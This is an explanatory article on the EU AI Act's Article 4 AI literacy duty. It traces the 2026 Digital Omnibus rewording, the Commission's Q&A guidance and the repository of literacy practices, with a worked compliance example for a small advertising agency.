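# The European Commission's guidance on the AI Act's AI literacy duty

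## Article 4: the duty of 2025 and its rewording in 2026

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. It bans certain practices and sets strict requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. It also has transparency rules and separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Article 4, in the opening chapter, is separate from these rules. It requires organisations that supply or use AI to work on their own people's understanding of it. The duty has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission began publishing guidance on it that month. A reworded Article 4 replaced the original on 27 July 2026, so readers of the guidance now need to know both versions.

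### Definitions

Article 3(56) of the Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its authority in the course of its work. A software company that sells a tool for ranking CVs is a provider, and the supermarket chain that buys the tool is a deployer. A small firm whose staff draft letters with a chatbot is also a deployer. Someone who uses the same chatbot for private purposes is neither.

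The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supports and partly enforces the Act, prepared the guidance on AI literacy. The AI Board brings together representatives of the member states and advises on applying the Act consistently. The AI Pact is a voluntary Commission scheme in which organisations pledge to prepare for the Act before its rules bind them.

### The original wording

The 2024 version of Article 4 was a single 77-word sentence. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows it struck through beneath the replacement text.

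The 2025 wording opened with "Providers and deployers of AI systems" and set no further condition, so the duty did not depend on whether a system was high-risk or on an organisation's staff numbers or turnover. The 2026 wording opens with the same words. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal network regulator, reads them in *AI literacy* as covering organisations of every size and sector, including those that use only general-purpose chatbots. Companies outside the EU also fall under the Act if people in the EU use their system's output. The Act's general exclusions apply, including those for military systems and systems built solely for scientific research.

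Article 4 covers the AI literacy of an organisation's staff and others who deal with the operation and use of AI systems on its behalf. The Bundesnetzagentur gives contractors and service providers as examples of the second group. The definition of AI literacy also extends to "affected persons", such as the applicants whose CVs the supermarket's tool ranks, but Article 4 does not require the supermarket to train them. An employee who has nothing to do with any AI system also seems to fall outside the wording.

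Organisations had to take measures that would give these people "a sufficient level" of AI literacy, and had to do so "to their best extent". The Act does not define "sufficient" or provide a scale or test for it. "To their best extent" tied the duty to what each organisation could manage, which would be less for a bakery than for a bank. It was also demanding, because an organisation that could easily have done more had not done its best.

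The rest of the sentence listed what organisations had to consider when choosing their measures: their staff's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, the context in which staff would use the system, and the people on whom they would use it. A data scientist and a ward nurse may work with the same diagnostic system but need different instruction, and the nurse's employer also has to consider the patients. These factors served in place of a definition of "sufficient", and the rewording left them unchanged.

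### The Commission's proposal

On 19 November 2025, less than ten months after the duty began to apply, the European Commission proposed to remove it for companies. The *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, was a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act. Under its version of Article 4, the Commission and the member states "shall encourage" providers and deployers to take measures. The proposal kept the phrase "sufficient level", but only as a goal that companies would be encouraged to pursue, and dropped "to their best extent".

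The Commission gave several reasons for the change. Stakeholders had reported that a uniform rule did not suit such a wide range of organisations, and the Commission considered the rule ineffective for that reason. Compliance also cost money, which burdened smaller firms most. The Commission added that AI literacy should be a strategic priority for companies regardless of legal obligations and penalties. Its explanatory memorandum described the existing obligation as "unspecified". The separate training obligations for deployers of high-risk systems were to remain.

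Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, reports the Commission's estimate that the literacy change would save businesses €222.75 million. That was the largest single item in a total of up to €429.5 million a year. The Commission made no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. This is hard to reconcile with its own figures, since more than half of the projected saving came from turning a binding duty on companies into encouragement.

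Niestadt reports that the European telecoms industry supported the change to the literacy duty, while the consumer organisation BEUC and the EU's data protection bodies opposed it. The Standing Committee of European Doctors wanted to keep the duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy.

### Council and Parliament

The member states disagreed about who should be responsible for AI literacy. According to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*, Austria, Poland and Bulgaria thought that at least some of the requirements should pass to the member states and the Commission, perhaps as recommendations or a request for standards. Malta, Belgium, Spain and France insisted that the responsibility should stay mainly with companies, but did not object to technical help from the EU. Several governments also wanted a more precise definition of AI literacy, but did not get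 one.

Cyprus, which held the Council's rotating presidency, kept the Commission's proposed shift to public bodies in its explanatory note of 13 February 2026, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (Council of the European Union, 2026). It added a paragraph clarifying that providers and deployers of high-risk systems still had to ensure appropriate training and competences. The note also mentions AI Board recommendations that would draw on European competence frameworks, which describe the digital skills people should have. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March. Niestadt (2026), in *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI*, describes that position as largely maintaining the Commission's proposal.

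Parliament put the duty back on companies in a softer form. Under the joint committee report of the European Parliament (2026), providers and deployers "shall take measures to support the improvement of AI literacy", but the obligation "does not cover any guarantee of a specific level" for any individual. The committees accepted part of the Commission's diagnosis, that a stringent obligation to reach a sufficient level did not suit every organisation. They deleted the claim that a general duty was ineffective and the passage about compliance costs. They thought the problem was the duty's strictness and that a milder duty would solve it. They also wanted the Commission to issue guidance on putting the duty into practice, and suggested public-private partnerships to help small firms. Parliament's Committee on Culture and Education, in an opinion attached to the report, proposed deleting the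 Commission's whole justification for the change.

Parliament adopted its position on 26 March, and negotiators from both institutions reached a deal early on 7 May 2026. Parliament's two lead committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, as reported in Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026). The full Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

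### The wording now in force

Parliament prevailed on the central question, so the duty still binds companies. The current text has three paragraphs instead of the original one. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces it from the EU's official database.

| | From 2 February 2025 | From 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | "Providers and deployers of AI systems" | Unchanged |
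| What they must do | "take measures to ensure, to their best extent" | "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" |
| Level to aim for | "a sufficient level of AI literacy" | None; no need to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual" |
| Whose literacy | Staff and others acting on the organisation's behalf | Unchanged |
| Factors to consider | Knowledge, experience, education, training, context of use, people affected | Unchanged |
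| Tasks of public bodies | None in Article 4 | Support, practical examples, recommendations |

"Support the development" differs by one word from Parliament's "support the improvement". The verb is still "shall take measures", so an organisation that takes none is still in breach. The measures must help people learn, taking account of who those people are and what they use the system for, but they no longer have to aim at a stated level.

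The second sentence of paragraph 1 concerns individuals. If a company trains its recruiters properly and one of them still misunderstands what the ranking tool does, that does not by itself put the company in breach. The sentence does not address cases where hardly anyone at the company understands the tool. An authority could still take this as a sign that the measures were poor or were never taken.

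Paragraph 2 requires the Commission and the member states to "support and facilitate" the efforts of providers and deployers, especially small and medium-sized enterprises, which are not exempt from the duty. The Commission must also use a single information platform to publish practical examples of how to comply. Its 2025 proposal identifies the website of the AI Act Service Desk as that platform. Publishing examples is a more modest task than issuing the guidance Parliament had wanted, and the public-private partnerships were dropped.

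Paragraph 3 requires the AI Board to adopt recommendations, including common objectives, and to take European competence frameworks into account. The idea comes from the Council's side of the negotiations. Recital 8 (an explanatory passage before the articles) of the amending regulation names two such frameworks: DigComp, which describes digital competence for citizens, and a framework on AI literacy for primary and secondary schools. The recommendations are for the Commission and the member states. Companies may find them useful, but paragraph 3 does not oblige companies to follow them.

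### Result or effort?

Commentators often describe the 2026 change to Article 4 as a move from what lawyers call a duty of result to a duty of effort. A haulier who undertakes to deliver a crate owes a result and is in breach if the crate does not arrive, whereas a doctor normally owes effort and is in breach only if the treatment was careless. The website Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 4 AI literacy deployer obligations* calls the original obligation "outcome-based". The German learning platform AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) presents it as new that organisations need not guarantee a certain level of competence in every individual, which suggests that they previously had to.

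In Recital 8, the legislators make the old Article 4 sound stricter than it was. They summarise it as an obligation "to ensure AI literacy" and refer to "stringent obligations to ensure a sufficient level", which is the best support for describing the old duty as one of result. But the recital omits the article's qualifier, "to their best extent", as did the Commission's proposal when it summarised the existing law. Both passages were meant to justify an amendment, so their drafters had a reason to make the old rule sound strict. A recital can help to interpret an article, but this one cannot remove words that were in the article for almost eighteen months.

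The description looks weak once those words are restored. The old text required organisations to take measures to the best of their ability, so an employer that had done its best with a slow learner already had a good defence in 2025. The new sentence about individuals mostly confirms what a careful reader could already have concluded, although having it in writing is of some use to a compliance officer.

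The larger change is in how much effort the duty requires. The 2025 wording required organisations to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, and an authority could judge their measures against that level. The 2026 wording drops both the sufficient level and the requirement to do their best. Suppose that the supermarket chain shows its recruiters a half-hour video about the CV tool, though it could easily afford a day's course. Under the 2025 wording, an authority could have asked whether the recruiters now knew enough and whether the chain had done what it could. Under the 2026 wording, the video counts as support for the development of literacy, and the authority would only need to ask whether it suited those recruiters, that tool and the applicants affected. A decent short video would probably pass that test, though a generic film about the history of AI might well fail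 it. It is therefore more accurate to call the rewording a move from a demanding duty of effort to a lighter one.

How much lighter the reworded duty is in practice depends on the authorities that apply it. The Bundesnetzagentur has updated its page to quote the new Article 4 in full and tells organisations that they need not guarantee specific levels of literacy. On the same page, it still advises them to "ensure a general understanding of AI", although the legislators removed the word "ensure" from the article.

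## What the Commission's Q&A says compliance requires

The Bundesnetzagentur's advice to "ensure a general understanding of AI" uses exactly the same words as the start of a list in the European Commission's *AI Literacy - Questions & Answers* (2025). This web page (the Q&A) is the Commission's main guidance on what Article 4 requires organisations to do. The AI Office wrote it for the original version of the duty.

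### Origin and status

The AI Office held a webinar on AI literacy on 20 February 2025, less than three weeks after the duty began to apply. It published the Q&A on 7 May. *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, describes the Q&A as building on the webinar. Many questions in the Q&A are ones a compliance department would ask, such as whether the data protection officer can also serve as AI officer.

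The Q&A is not binding. In February 2025 the Commission published formal guidelines on the Act's definition of an AI system and its prohibited practices. When asked whether Article 4 would get similar guidelines, the AI Office replied that "for the moment" it would offer examples, webinars and the Q&A itself. It did not promise a rubric for testing compliance. The Commission later told governments, in a Council of the European Union document on the Digital Omnibus, that specifying Article 4 further was "challenging", and suggested continuing with voluntary guidance.

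A company that follows the Q&A therefore gets no presumption of compliance, and the national authorities that enforce Article 4 may read it differently. But they would probably hesitate to penalise a company for doing what the Commission recommended, and some have adopted the advice. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, reproduces the 2025 answers on its website in *Article 4*.

The Commission updated the Q&A on 27 July 2026, the day the new Article 4 took effect. The answers described below date from July 2025, and at least some of them did not change in the update. *EU AI Act Article 4* (Clemens, 2026), a guide for freelancers, quotes the updated page on certificates, internal records and the use of ChatGPT, and the quoted wording is the same as in 2025.

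### The four minimum steps

The AI Office declined to impose "strict requirements" on literacy programmes, because the topic is broad and the technology changes quickly. It nevertheless listed in the Q&A what providers and deployers should do "as a minimum" to comply:

- (a) Ensure a general understanding of AI in the organisation: what AI is, how it works, which AI the organisation uses, and what its opportunities and dangers are.
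- (b) Consider the organisation's role: whether it develops AI systems or only uses systems that others have developed.
- (c) Consider the risks of those systems: what employees need to know when dealing with them, and whether they need to know how to reduce the risks.
- (d) Build the literacy measures on this analysis, taking account of what people already know, the sector and purpose of use, and the people affected.

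Most of the work of complying is preparation. An organisation cannot tell its staff which AI it uses until it has made a list, which may take a while if employees sign up for tools on their own.

Step (a) refers to understanding "within their organisation", which could mean every employee. But elsewhere in the Q&A, the AI Office describes the target group as anyone "directly dealing with an AI system", which fits Article 4 better. The Society for Computers and Law's *AI Literacy* similarly expects a low standard, or none, for cleaners and maintenance staff who never use AI.

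An organisation's role matters because developers and users need to know different things. The developers of a CV-ranking tool have to understand how skewed training data can distort the ranking, while the recruiters who use it have to know how far to trust a score. One company can have both roles. Under the Act's definitions, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. A firm that builds a tool under its own name for its own staff is therefore both a provider and a deployer, and has to teach both the developers and the staff who use the tool.

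The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A chatbot that gets facts wrong every day may do less damage than a screening tool that errs less often, because the tool's errors can keep someone from getting a job. The AI Office wrote that "additional measures might be relevant" for high-risk systems, but did not name any.

The factors in step (d) come from Article 4. The AI Office confirmed that an organisation may train people at different levels, and it set no special requirements for any sector, including finance and healthcare. It encouraged but did not require organisations to cover the AI Act and principles of ethics and governance.

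The Commission described its own staff programme in the same document. The programme has separate learning packages for generalists, managers and developers, and each package sorts courses into essential, highly recommended and recommended. Staff also get learning materials for each AI tool they can use and regular question-and-answer sessions. A small firm could not copy all of this, but it could give everyone the same introduction and add material for each role and tool.

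### Who needs to learn

Article 4 also covers "other persons" who deal with AI systems on an organisation's behalf. According to the Q&A, these are people "broadly under the organisational remit", such as a contractor, a service provider or a client. Including clients is odd, since they normally act for themselves. The law firm Travers Smith, in *The EU AI Act's AI literacy requirement*, calls this "perhaps a surprising interpretation" and expects that organisations would have to do less for clients than for employees. The Bundesnetzagentur does not list clients among its examples. An organisation could reasonably include only clients who operate its AI systems on its behalf, which will be rare.

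In the AI Office's view, the AI system and its risk determine whether a service provider must promise AI literacy in its contract. The provider's staff need the skills for the task, just as the hiring organisation's own employees do. *Take-Aways (AI)*, a commentary on the Swiss data law website datenrecht.ch, predicts that more service contracts will include training clauses.

According to the AI Office, a company whose employees use ChatGPT to write advertising text or translate has to comply, and should inform them of specific risks such as hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible but false statements. datenrecht.ch correctly concludes that the duty has no minimum threshold. The example also shows how little the AI Office expected at the lower end, since it mentioned informing employees about risks but not a training course.

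People with a degree or experience in AI development normally count as literate without further action. But the AI Office said the organisation should check that they know its particular systems, since someone who builds image classifiers may never have worked with a recruitment tool. It should also check whether they lack legal or ethical knowledge. For example, an engineer can understand how a model ranks applicants without knowing when the ranking amounts to unlawful discrimination.

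Having a person review a system's output before anyone acts on it, often called keeping a human in the loop, does not replace AI literacy either. The AI Office pointed out that reviewers need skills suited to the system they are checking.

### What organisations do not have to do

The Q&A does not require organisations to measure their employees' knowledge, obtain certificates, appoint an AI officer or set up an AI governance board. They "can keep" an internal record of training and other guidance, but this is optional.

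Under the original Article 4, the Commission's answer on measurement was hard to apply because organisations had to aim for a sufficient level of literacy but did not have to check whether anyone had reached it. There was a practical reason not to require tests, since a compulsory workplace test would have had little to build on. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief by the European think tank Interface, cites a 2024 review of AI literacy tests developed by researchers. The validated tests were designed for students and the general population, few had undergone more than basic checks, and none had been tested across cultures. Interface still recommends that employers assess learning in proportion to the risk, because an attendance list shows only that a session took place. It advises against certification until better tests exist, since certificates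 could encourage box-ticking and untested courses.

The law does not require organisations to keep records, but the Bundesnetzagentur recommends that they do so they can prove their compliance at any time. It suggests noting the type of measure, its content and length, and who took part.

### Is training mandatory?

Two neighbouring answers in the Q&A seem to conflict. In one, the AI Office says it does not intend to impose "strict requirements or mandatory trainings". In the other, it warns that relying on a system's instructions for use, or asking staff to read them, "might be ineffective and insufficient" in many cases. These instructions are the provider's information about the system's purpose and proper use. If handing them out is not enough, some form of training looks compulsory after all.

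Part of the conflict disappears because the AI Office, which stated what it did not intend to impose, does not enforce Article 4. The duty comes from the Act, which requires "measures" but leaves their form open. A workshop, a supervised trial or a short guide with examples from the company's own work could all qualify, but any measure must be able to teach the people it is meant for something they need to know.

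Instructions for use often fail for that reason. The provider writes them for all its customers, without knowing what a given team already understands or whom its decisions will affect. They may be enough for experienced staff using a simple tool, and the AI Office allows for this with the words "might be" and "in many cases". It was stricter at the end of the same answer, where it wrote that instructions are "not sufficient" and "further measures are necessary". That passage follows a reference to Article 26, which concerns high-risk systems, so it would be a mistake to apply it to every simple tool, such as a spelling checker.

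### The 2025 answers under the new Article 4

Steps (b), (c) and (d) largely apply the factors that the rewording left unchanged, so they remain a sound way to choose measures. Step (a) now goes beyond the law because it uses the word "ensure", but an inventory and an introduction are still sensible.

The Q&A's answers that tests, certificates, officers and boards are not required now have even stronger support, because a lighter duty is unlikely to require formalities that the heavier one did not. The answers about contractors and ChatGPT also still apply, because the article covers the same people and systems. The Q&A's description of the duty as one to "ensure a sufficient level" of literacy no longer holds, and neither does the reminder of that level in the answer on measurement.

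The warning about instructions for use now has less support. The Society for Computers and Law argued that a token effort would probably not be enough because the law required an organisation's "best" measures, but the article no longer contains that word. An organisation can still fall short if it gives everyone the same manual, since it must take account of each person's knowledge and the context of use. However, a company that adds a page of its own advice to a clear manual has a better defence than it would have had in 2025.

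The new wording may be slightly stricter about experts. Under the old text, a company did not have to do anything more for its AI engineers once their AI literacy was sufficient. Read literally, the new text requires measures to support the development of everyone's literacy, including theirs. Since the measures must reflect what people already know, an occasional update on new systems or legal changes should be enough for an engineer.

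### A worked example

At a hypothetical advertising agency with 40 employees, writers draft copy with a chatbot and the personnel office screens job applicants with a purchased tool. The screening tool is a high-risk system.

For step (a), the office manager asks every team which AI it uses and learns of another tool, a transcription app that two account managers have been using for client meetings. The agency then holds a one-hour introduction for everyone who works with AI, covering how language models produce text, which tools the agency has approved and what can go wrong.

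Under step (b), the agency is a deployer because it bought all three systems from other companies and uses them for its own work. It would become a provider if it commissioned a chatbot and sold its clients access under the agency's name.

Under step (c), the risks differ by tool. The chatbot can invent a product claim that ends up in a published advert, and writers can paste a client's confidential plans into it. The transcription app raises a similar confidentiality problem. The screening tool can reject good applicants or disadvantage a group such as older people, and a busy recruiter may accept its scores without looking at the applications. The people harmed are outsiders who may never learn why they were turned down.

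In step (d), the agency turns this into measures for each group. It also includes four freelance writers who use its chatbot account.

| Group | What they need | What the agency records |
|---|---|---|
| 26 writers and account managers | A 90-minute session on finding invented facts in real drafts; rules on client data and checking claims | Date, length, content and names; the rules |
| 4 freelance writers | The same session and rules | The same details |
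| 2 personnel officers | A half-day on the screening tool: what the scores mean, how it can discriminate, when to override it | Content and names; why they need more depth; who may override the tool |
| 3 team heads who interview shortlisted applicants | A short briefing on how the tool makes the shortlist and how to ask for rejected applications | Date, content and names |
| 1 IT administrator with a degree in machine learning | No technical basics; a session on discrimination and data protection law | Her qualifications and the reason for the different session |
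| 8 finance and office staff who use no AI | Nothing under Article 4, though they may join the introduction | That they use no AI, with a date for checking again |

Together with the list of tools, these notes would fill three or four pages. That is proportionate for an agency with 40 employees, since Clemens considers a one-page note and a short training record enough for a freelancer who works alone. The agency reviews the file once a year and whenever it buys a new tool, and its employees don't take an exam.

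If the agency cannot design the sessions itself, it can ask for help from a European Digital Innovation Hub, one of 251 centres that help smaller firms and public bodies with digital technology. According to the Q&A, 80% of these hubs already offer AI services, including training and workshops.

### High-risk systems and Article 26

The two personnel officers will eventually come under a second duty. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The AI Office cited this requirement in the Q&A as a parallel to Article 4. It added that literacy reinforces Article 14, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them.

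Article 26 is stricter than Article 4. Article 4 requires the agency to help its personnel officers learn, but not to guarantee what any of them knows, while Article 26 allows it to assign oversight only to someone competent to do it. If an officer attends the half-day training and still cannot tell when to override the tool, the agency may have met Article 4, but Article 26 would require it to train her further or choose somebody else. She also needs the authority to depart from the tool's ranking, so training her is not enough if her manager forbids it. The European Union's amending regulation changed the articles on either side of Article 26 but did not change its wording.

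The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for recruitment tools and other high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 4, which until then is the Act's only training duty for the agency's personnel officers. The firmest sentence in the Q&A, that "further measures are necessary", relies on an obligation that does not yet apply. A transitional rule in Article 111 may also exempt tools already on the market until their design changes significantly.

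The agency would still be unwise to give its personnel officers only the chatbot session until then. Article 4 already requires it to consider the applicants on whom it uses the tool, and they have as much to lose in 2026 as in 2028. Interface recommends planning literacy measures together with the duties in Articles 14 and 26 to avoid doing the work twice. For people who oversee high-risk systems, it proposes a documented assessment of their competence and a written assignment of the role, with a review at least once a year. Article 4 requires neither document, but both would help the agency show in December 2027 that it had chosen competent people.

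## The repository of AI literacy practices

The AI Office offered examples instead of formal guidelines. They are in a separate collection, the repository of AI literacy practices, where organisations describe in their own words how they teach their people about AI. The Commission publishes these accounts without judging them.

### From a survey to a searchable site

The AI Office began collecting practices before the duty applied, surveying AI Pact members between December 2024 and February 2025, according to the European Commission's skills policy web page, *AI talent, skills and literacy*. The first edition of the repository, *Living Repository of AI Literacy Practices* (2025), is a PDF dated 31 January 2025. It went online on 4 February, two days after Article 4 began to apply. Its launch page is the Commission's *Living repository to foster learning and exchange on AI literacy* (2025).

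By early April the repository held more than 20 practices, all from AI Pact members. The AI Office then ran a second survey, open to every organisation, until June. The European Digital Innovation Hubs Network's *New survey to gather practices for the AI literacy living repository* (2025) asked the hubs to pass the survey on to the small firms and public bodies they advise.

The repository was relaunched on 19 November 2025 as a searchable site with more than 40 practices (European Digital Innovation Hubs Network, *Updated Repository of AI Literacy Practices*, 2025). On the same day, the Commission proposed removing the AI literacy duty for companies. Visitors to the European Commission's site can filter the practices by type of organisation and type of practice, and read machine translations in other EU languages. Some of the added practices go beyond Article 4's scope. The App Association,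 for example, produces resources for a community of small software developers rather than its own staff.

For an overview, the Commission referred readers to a summary analysis it had made with the Artificial Intelligence Skills Alliance (ARISA), an EU-funded project. On the day of the relaunch, one reader asked twice in the comments under the Commission's *Revamped repository of AI literacy practices* where the link to the analysis was. In July 2026 another commenter, Vasile Anton, described its finding that organisations with more mature AI governance and deployment also tend to have more structured literacy programmes. Anton wondered whether literacy results from that maturity or helps to bring it about. The analysis cannot settle the question because it covers only about forty organisations, all of which volunteered, and well-organised companies may also write better-organised entries.

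### The form, the check and the disclaimer

In the edition of 16 April 2025, the EU AI Office's *Living Repository of AI Literacy Practices* (2025), all entries follow the same form. An organisation gives its size, headquarters and sector, ticks whether it is a provider or a deployer, and describes its AI systems. It then names the people it teaches and classes its practice as fully implemented, partially rolled out or planned. Under the remaining headings, it explains:

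- how the practice takes account of people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training;
- how it takes account of the context in which they use the systems;
- what impact it has had, and how the organisation monitors this;
- which challenges it has addressed and which remain;
- what the organisation plans to change.

The first two headings come from Article 4. The article also requires organisations to consider the people on whom they use AI, but these people have no separate heading. Some contributors mention them anyway. Gjensidige, a Norwegian insurer, says in the description of its systems that they affect all its private customers.

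The European Commission says the AI Office checks only that an entry meets "minimum criteria of transparency and reliability" before accepting it. On its skills page, the Commission does not define these criteria or mention any visits, interviews or tests.

According to the repository's disclaimer, copying a practice does not automatically create a presumption of compliance, and publication does not mean the Commission has endorsed or evaluated the practice. A presumption of compliance is a legal rule that treats following a recognised document as meeting a duty unless someone shows otherwise.

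Copying a published practice does not guarantee compliance, because Article 4 requires measures to suit an organisation's own people and systems. A course that works for an insurer's actuaries may be useless to a supermarket's recruiters. A company that adapts a published practice and can explain its changes still has something sensible to show an authority.

### The April 2025 edition in numbers

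The April edition contains entries from 28 organisations, all of them AI Pact members.

| Size | Fully implemented | Partially rolled out | Planned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (250 or more employees) | 10 | 8 | 1 | 19 |
| Medium (50 to 249) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Small (16 to 49) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Micro (1 to 15) | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 1 | 28 |

Fifteen of the 28 contributors, including IBM, Palantir and Telefónica, listed information and communication technology among their sectors. Most of the nine smaller contributors are also technology companies. The collection includes no hospital, school or supermarket, so a small business that only uses a chatbot will find few entries from firms like itself.

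Some contributors also have a commercial interest in the subject. AI & Partners, a Dutch firm, devotes much of its entry to a scanner that finds an organisation's AI systems and sorts them into the AI Act's risk categories. Credo AI, which offers an AI governance platform and trains other organisations, writes that the platform "acts as a literacy enabler". These entries also serve as advertising, though the firms' training may be good.

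### Generali, Dedalus and Asimov AI

Assicurazioni Generali, a large Italian insurer, uses AI throughout its business, from pricing to claims. Its AI courses are part of a digital retraining programme for all employees, launched in 2019, before the AI Act. Everyone can take basic courses on what AI is and how Generali uses it. Employees who work with AI systems can go on to intermediate courses on how those systems work and how to use them responsibly. Developers have advanced classes with outside experts. Generali assesses people before admitting them to the intermediate and advanced levels, so that nobody takes a course that is too hard or too easy. With universities and research centres, it also runs internal academies that train data scientists and teach AI skills to actuaries and accountants.

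Generali reports that more than 5,200 employees had the opportunity to fill posts related to science and technology, that the roles of about 40% of participants changed after training, and that the new skills led to over 18 new services. These figures measure the results of retraining rather than AI literacy. An employee can become a data scientist without learning to recognise an unfair claims decision, and some of the 40% would have changed roles anyway. Generali also tracks attendance, completion, satisfaction and the increase in participants' skills. The increase in skills is the closest of these to AI literacy, but Generali gives no figure for it.

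Dedalus Healthcare, another large Italian company, supplies software to the health sector. Its staff use AI assistants such as Copilot for administrative work. Some of its products schedule operations or turn dictation into clinical notes. Others, which it classes as high-risk, predict complications in hospital patients. Dedalus has trained its executive committee and plans different content for each specialist group. Lawyers, data protection officers and compliance staff will learn more about the technology, while developers and engineers will learn more about the law. This plan takes account of what each group already knows, as Article 4 requires.

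Dedalus was still planning its general course for all employees in April 2025. It had wanted to train the whole workforce, but decided to begin with the departments most involved in applying the AI Act. It also struggled to choose topics that would suit everyone. It reported growing interest from employees after the early sessions but had no figures, and planned to track attendance and completion. The duty had applied to its Copilot users since February, so an authority could have asked what training they had received in the meantime. Training the doctors who use its products is mainly up to the hospitals that employ them.

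Asimov AI, an Italian company with at most 15 employees, sells AI tools for legislative work to public institutions, companies and associations. Its entry focuses on its customers. After signing a contract, it holds one or more induction calls with the team that will use the platform. It assumes that these officials know little about AI but a lot about legislation, so it explains the models through their own tasks. It gives particular attention to hallucinations, explaining why they occur in legislative work, what damage they can do and how far they can be prevented.

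Asimov AI reports that customers have become more confident and competent. Its chief executive regularly calls them to ask whether the initial training has improved their understanding. The calls cost little and may well reveal problems, but customers are unlikely to tell a supplier's chief executive that they learned nothing. The company could not afford to teach customers outside these calls and would like to set up an academy when it has more money. As deployers, the customers have their own duty under Article 4, and training like this helps them more than a manual would.

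### What the entries can show

Organisations volunteered for the repository and wrote their own entries, so it cannot show how common good training is. A survey by Cedefop, the EU's vocational training agency, found that about one in three European workers uses or interacts with AI tools at work, but only about 15% have had any AI-related training (reported in Milikic, *AI literacy at work*).

The entries are also weak evidence that the training works, because most contributors that give details count activity. Booking.com counts how many of its legal and public affairs staff watch its videos or listen to the podcast version, and how many join an internal discussion group. Criteo, an advertising technology company, reports 17 sessions since 2016 with more than 130 participants. Eyer, a Norwegian start-up with four or five employees, counts how many people use AI tools after training, a measure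 that doesn't show whether they check the tools' answers.

The German energy company EnBW comes closer to measuring what people learned. It reports a marked improvement in standardised tests but does not name the tests or give the scores. AI & Partners calls its impact "substantial" but gives no figures.

The repository is more useful as a source of ideas and of information about the obstacles companies face. A company gains little by admitting problems in public, so its admissions are easier to believe than its reported successes. Criteo found its course demanding in content and time, and needs more in-house trainers. It also dropped a requirement that every participant bring their own project. Someone planning a similar course can learn from these difficulties even without test results for Criteo's participants.

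### Interface's tiers and the case for flexibility

Interface was more critical in the PDF version of its August 2026 brief, where it concluded that nobody had yet published evidence that an AI literacy programme, whether run by a company or a public body, achieves what Article 4 requires. The web version, which takes account of the article's new wording, omits this claim. The claim was stronger under the old wording because it is harder to show that a programme brings people to a sufficient level of AI literacy than that it supports their learning.

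Interface criticizes the lack of validated workplace tests, as well as the purpose and quality of corporate training. Companies mostly teach people to be productive with AI, while the law is about understanding how AI fails. Because the Commission requires no certificate, sellers can also market courses that look compliant without checking whether anyone learned anything. Eyer's measure fits this criticism, but Asimov AI's sessions on hallucinations do not.

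Interface proposes three tiers, based on how much people work with AI and how serious the consequences are. Each tier includes the content of the one before.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | What they should learn | What the employer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Relevant staff, contractors and service providers | What AI is, which systems the organisation uses, general risks, where to report problems | Awareness training or an equivalent measure |
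| Operational | People whose role requires them to use AI | How their systems fail, how to check outputs, legal and ethical duties | Training for each system, with written reasons for the choice |
| Oversight | People who operate or oversee high-risk systems | How to detect malfunction and bias, when to intervene or override | A competence assessment and an oversight assignment |

In the earlier advertising agency example, the writers would be in the operational tier and the two personnel officers in the oversight tier. The tiers are based on roles and don't account for technical background, which Article 4 requires employers to consider. An employer would therefore have to use the tier to decide what someone needs to know, then find out how much of it they already know.

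Interface also wants a European benchmark for the content of each tier and a validated way to test whether training works. It points to Britain, where the public body Skills England has set a benchmark for basic workplace AI skills. People who complete free courses assessed against that benchmark receive a government-backed digital badge. For the baseline tier, Interface recommends courses such as Finland's free Elements of AI, which has had more than two million enrolments.

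The repository supports the AI Office's decision not to impose strict requirements. Generali can run academies with universities, while Asimov AI has to fit its teaching into customer calls. A compulsory curriculum would be either too hard for Asimov AI to deliver or very easy for Generali.

That is a good argument against a fixed curriculum, but a weaker one against better measurement. Companies could teach in very different ways and still use the same test of whether people recognise when an AI has made up an answer. A common test would work best for the baseline tier, where everyone learns roughly the same things. A test for the oversight tier, where mistakes do the most harm, would be much harder to design, because knowing when to override a recruitment tool, for example, depends on the tool. Interface's proposal would probably improve introductory courses sooner than it improved oversight.

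### Practical examples under the new Article 4

Article 4(2) now requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply. The repository, an obvious place to look for them, currently describes what organisations do, whether or not that meets the duty. Dedalus's entry is useful, but it would be an odd example of compliance because Dedalus's general course did not yet exist.

The Commission could keep the part of its disclaimer about presumption of compliance. An example can illustrate the law without guaranteeing that everyone who copies it complies, since their staff and systems may differ. The statement that publication implies no evaluation is harder to keep, because presenting a practice as a way to comply requires judging that it complies, at least in the circumstances described. The Commission could assess selected entries from the repository, or write hypothetical examples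 to avoid vouching for any particular company.

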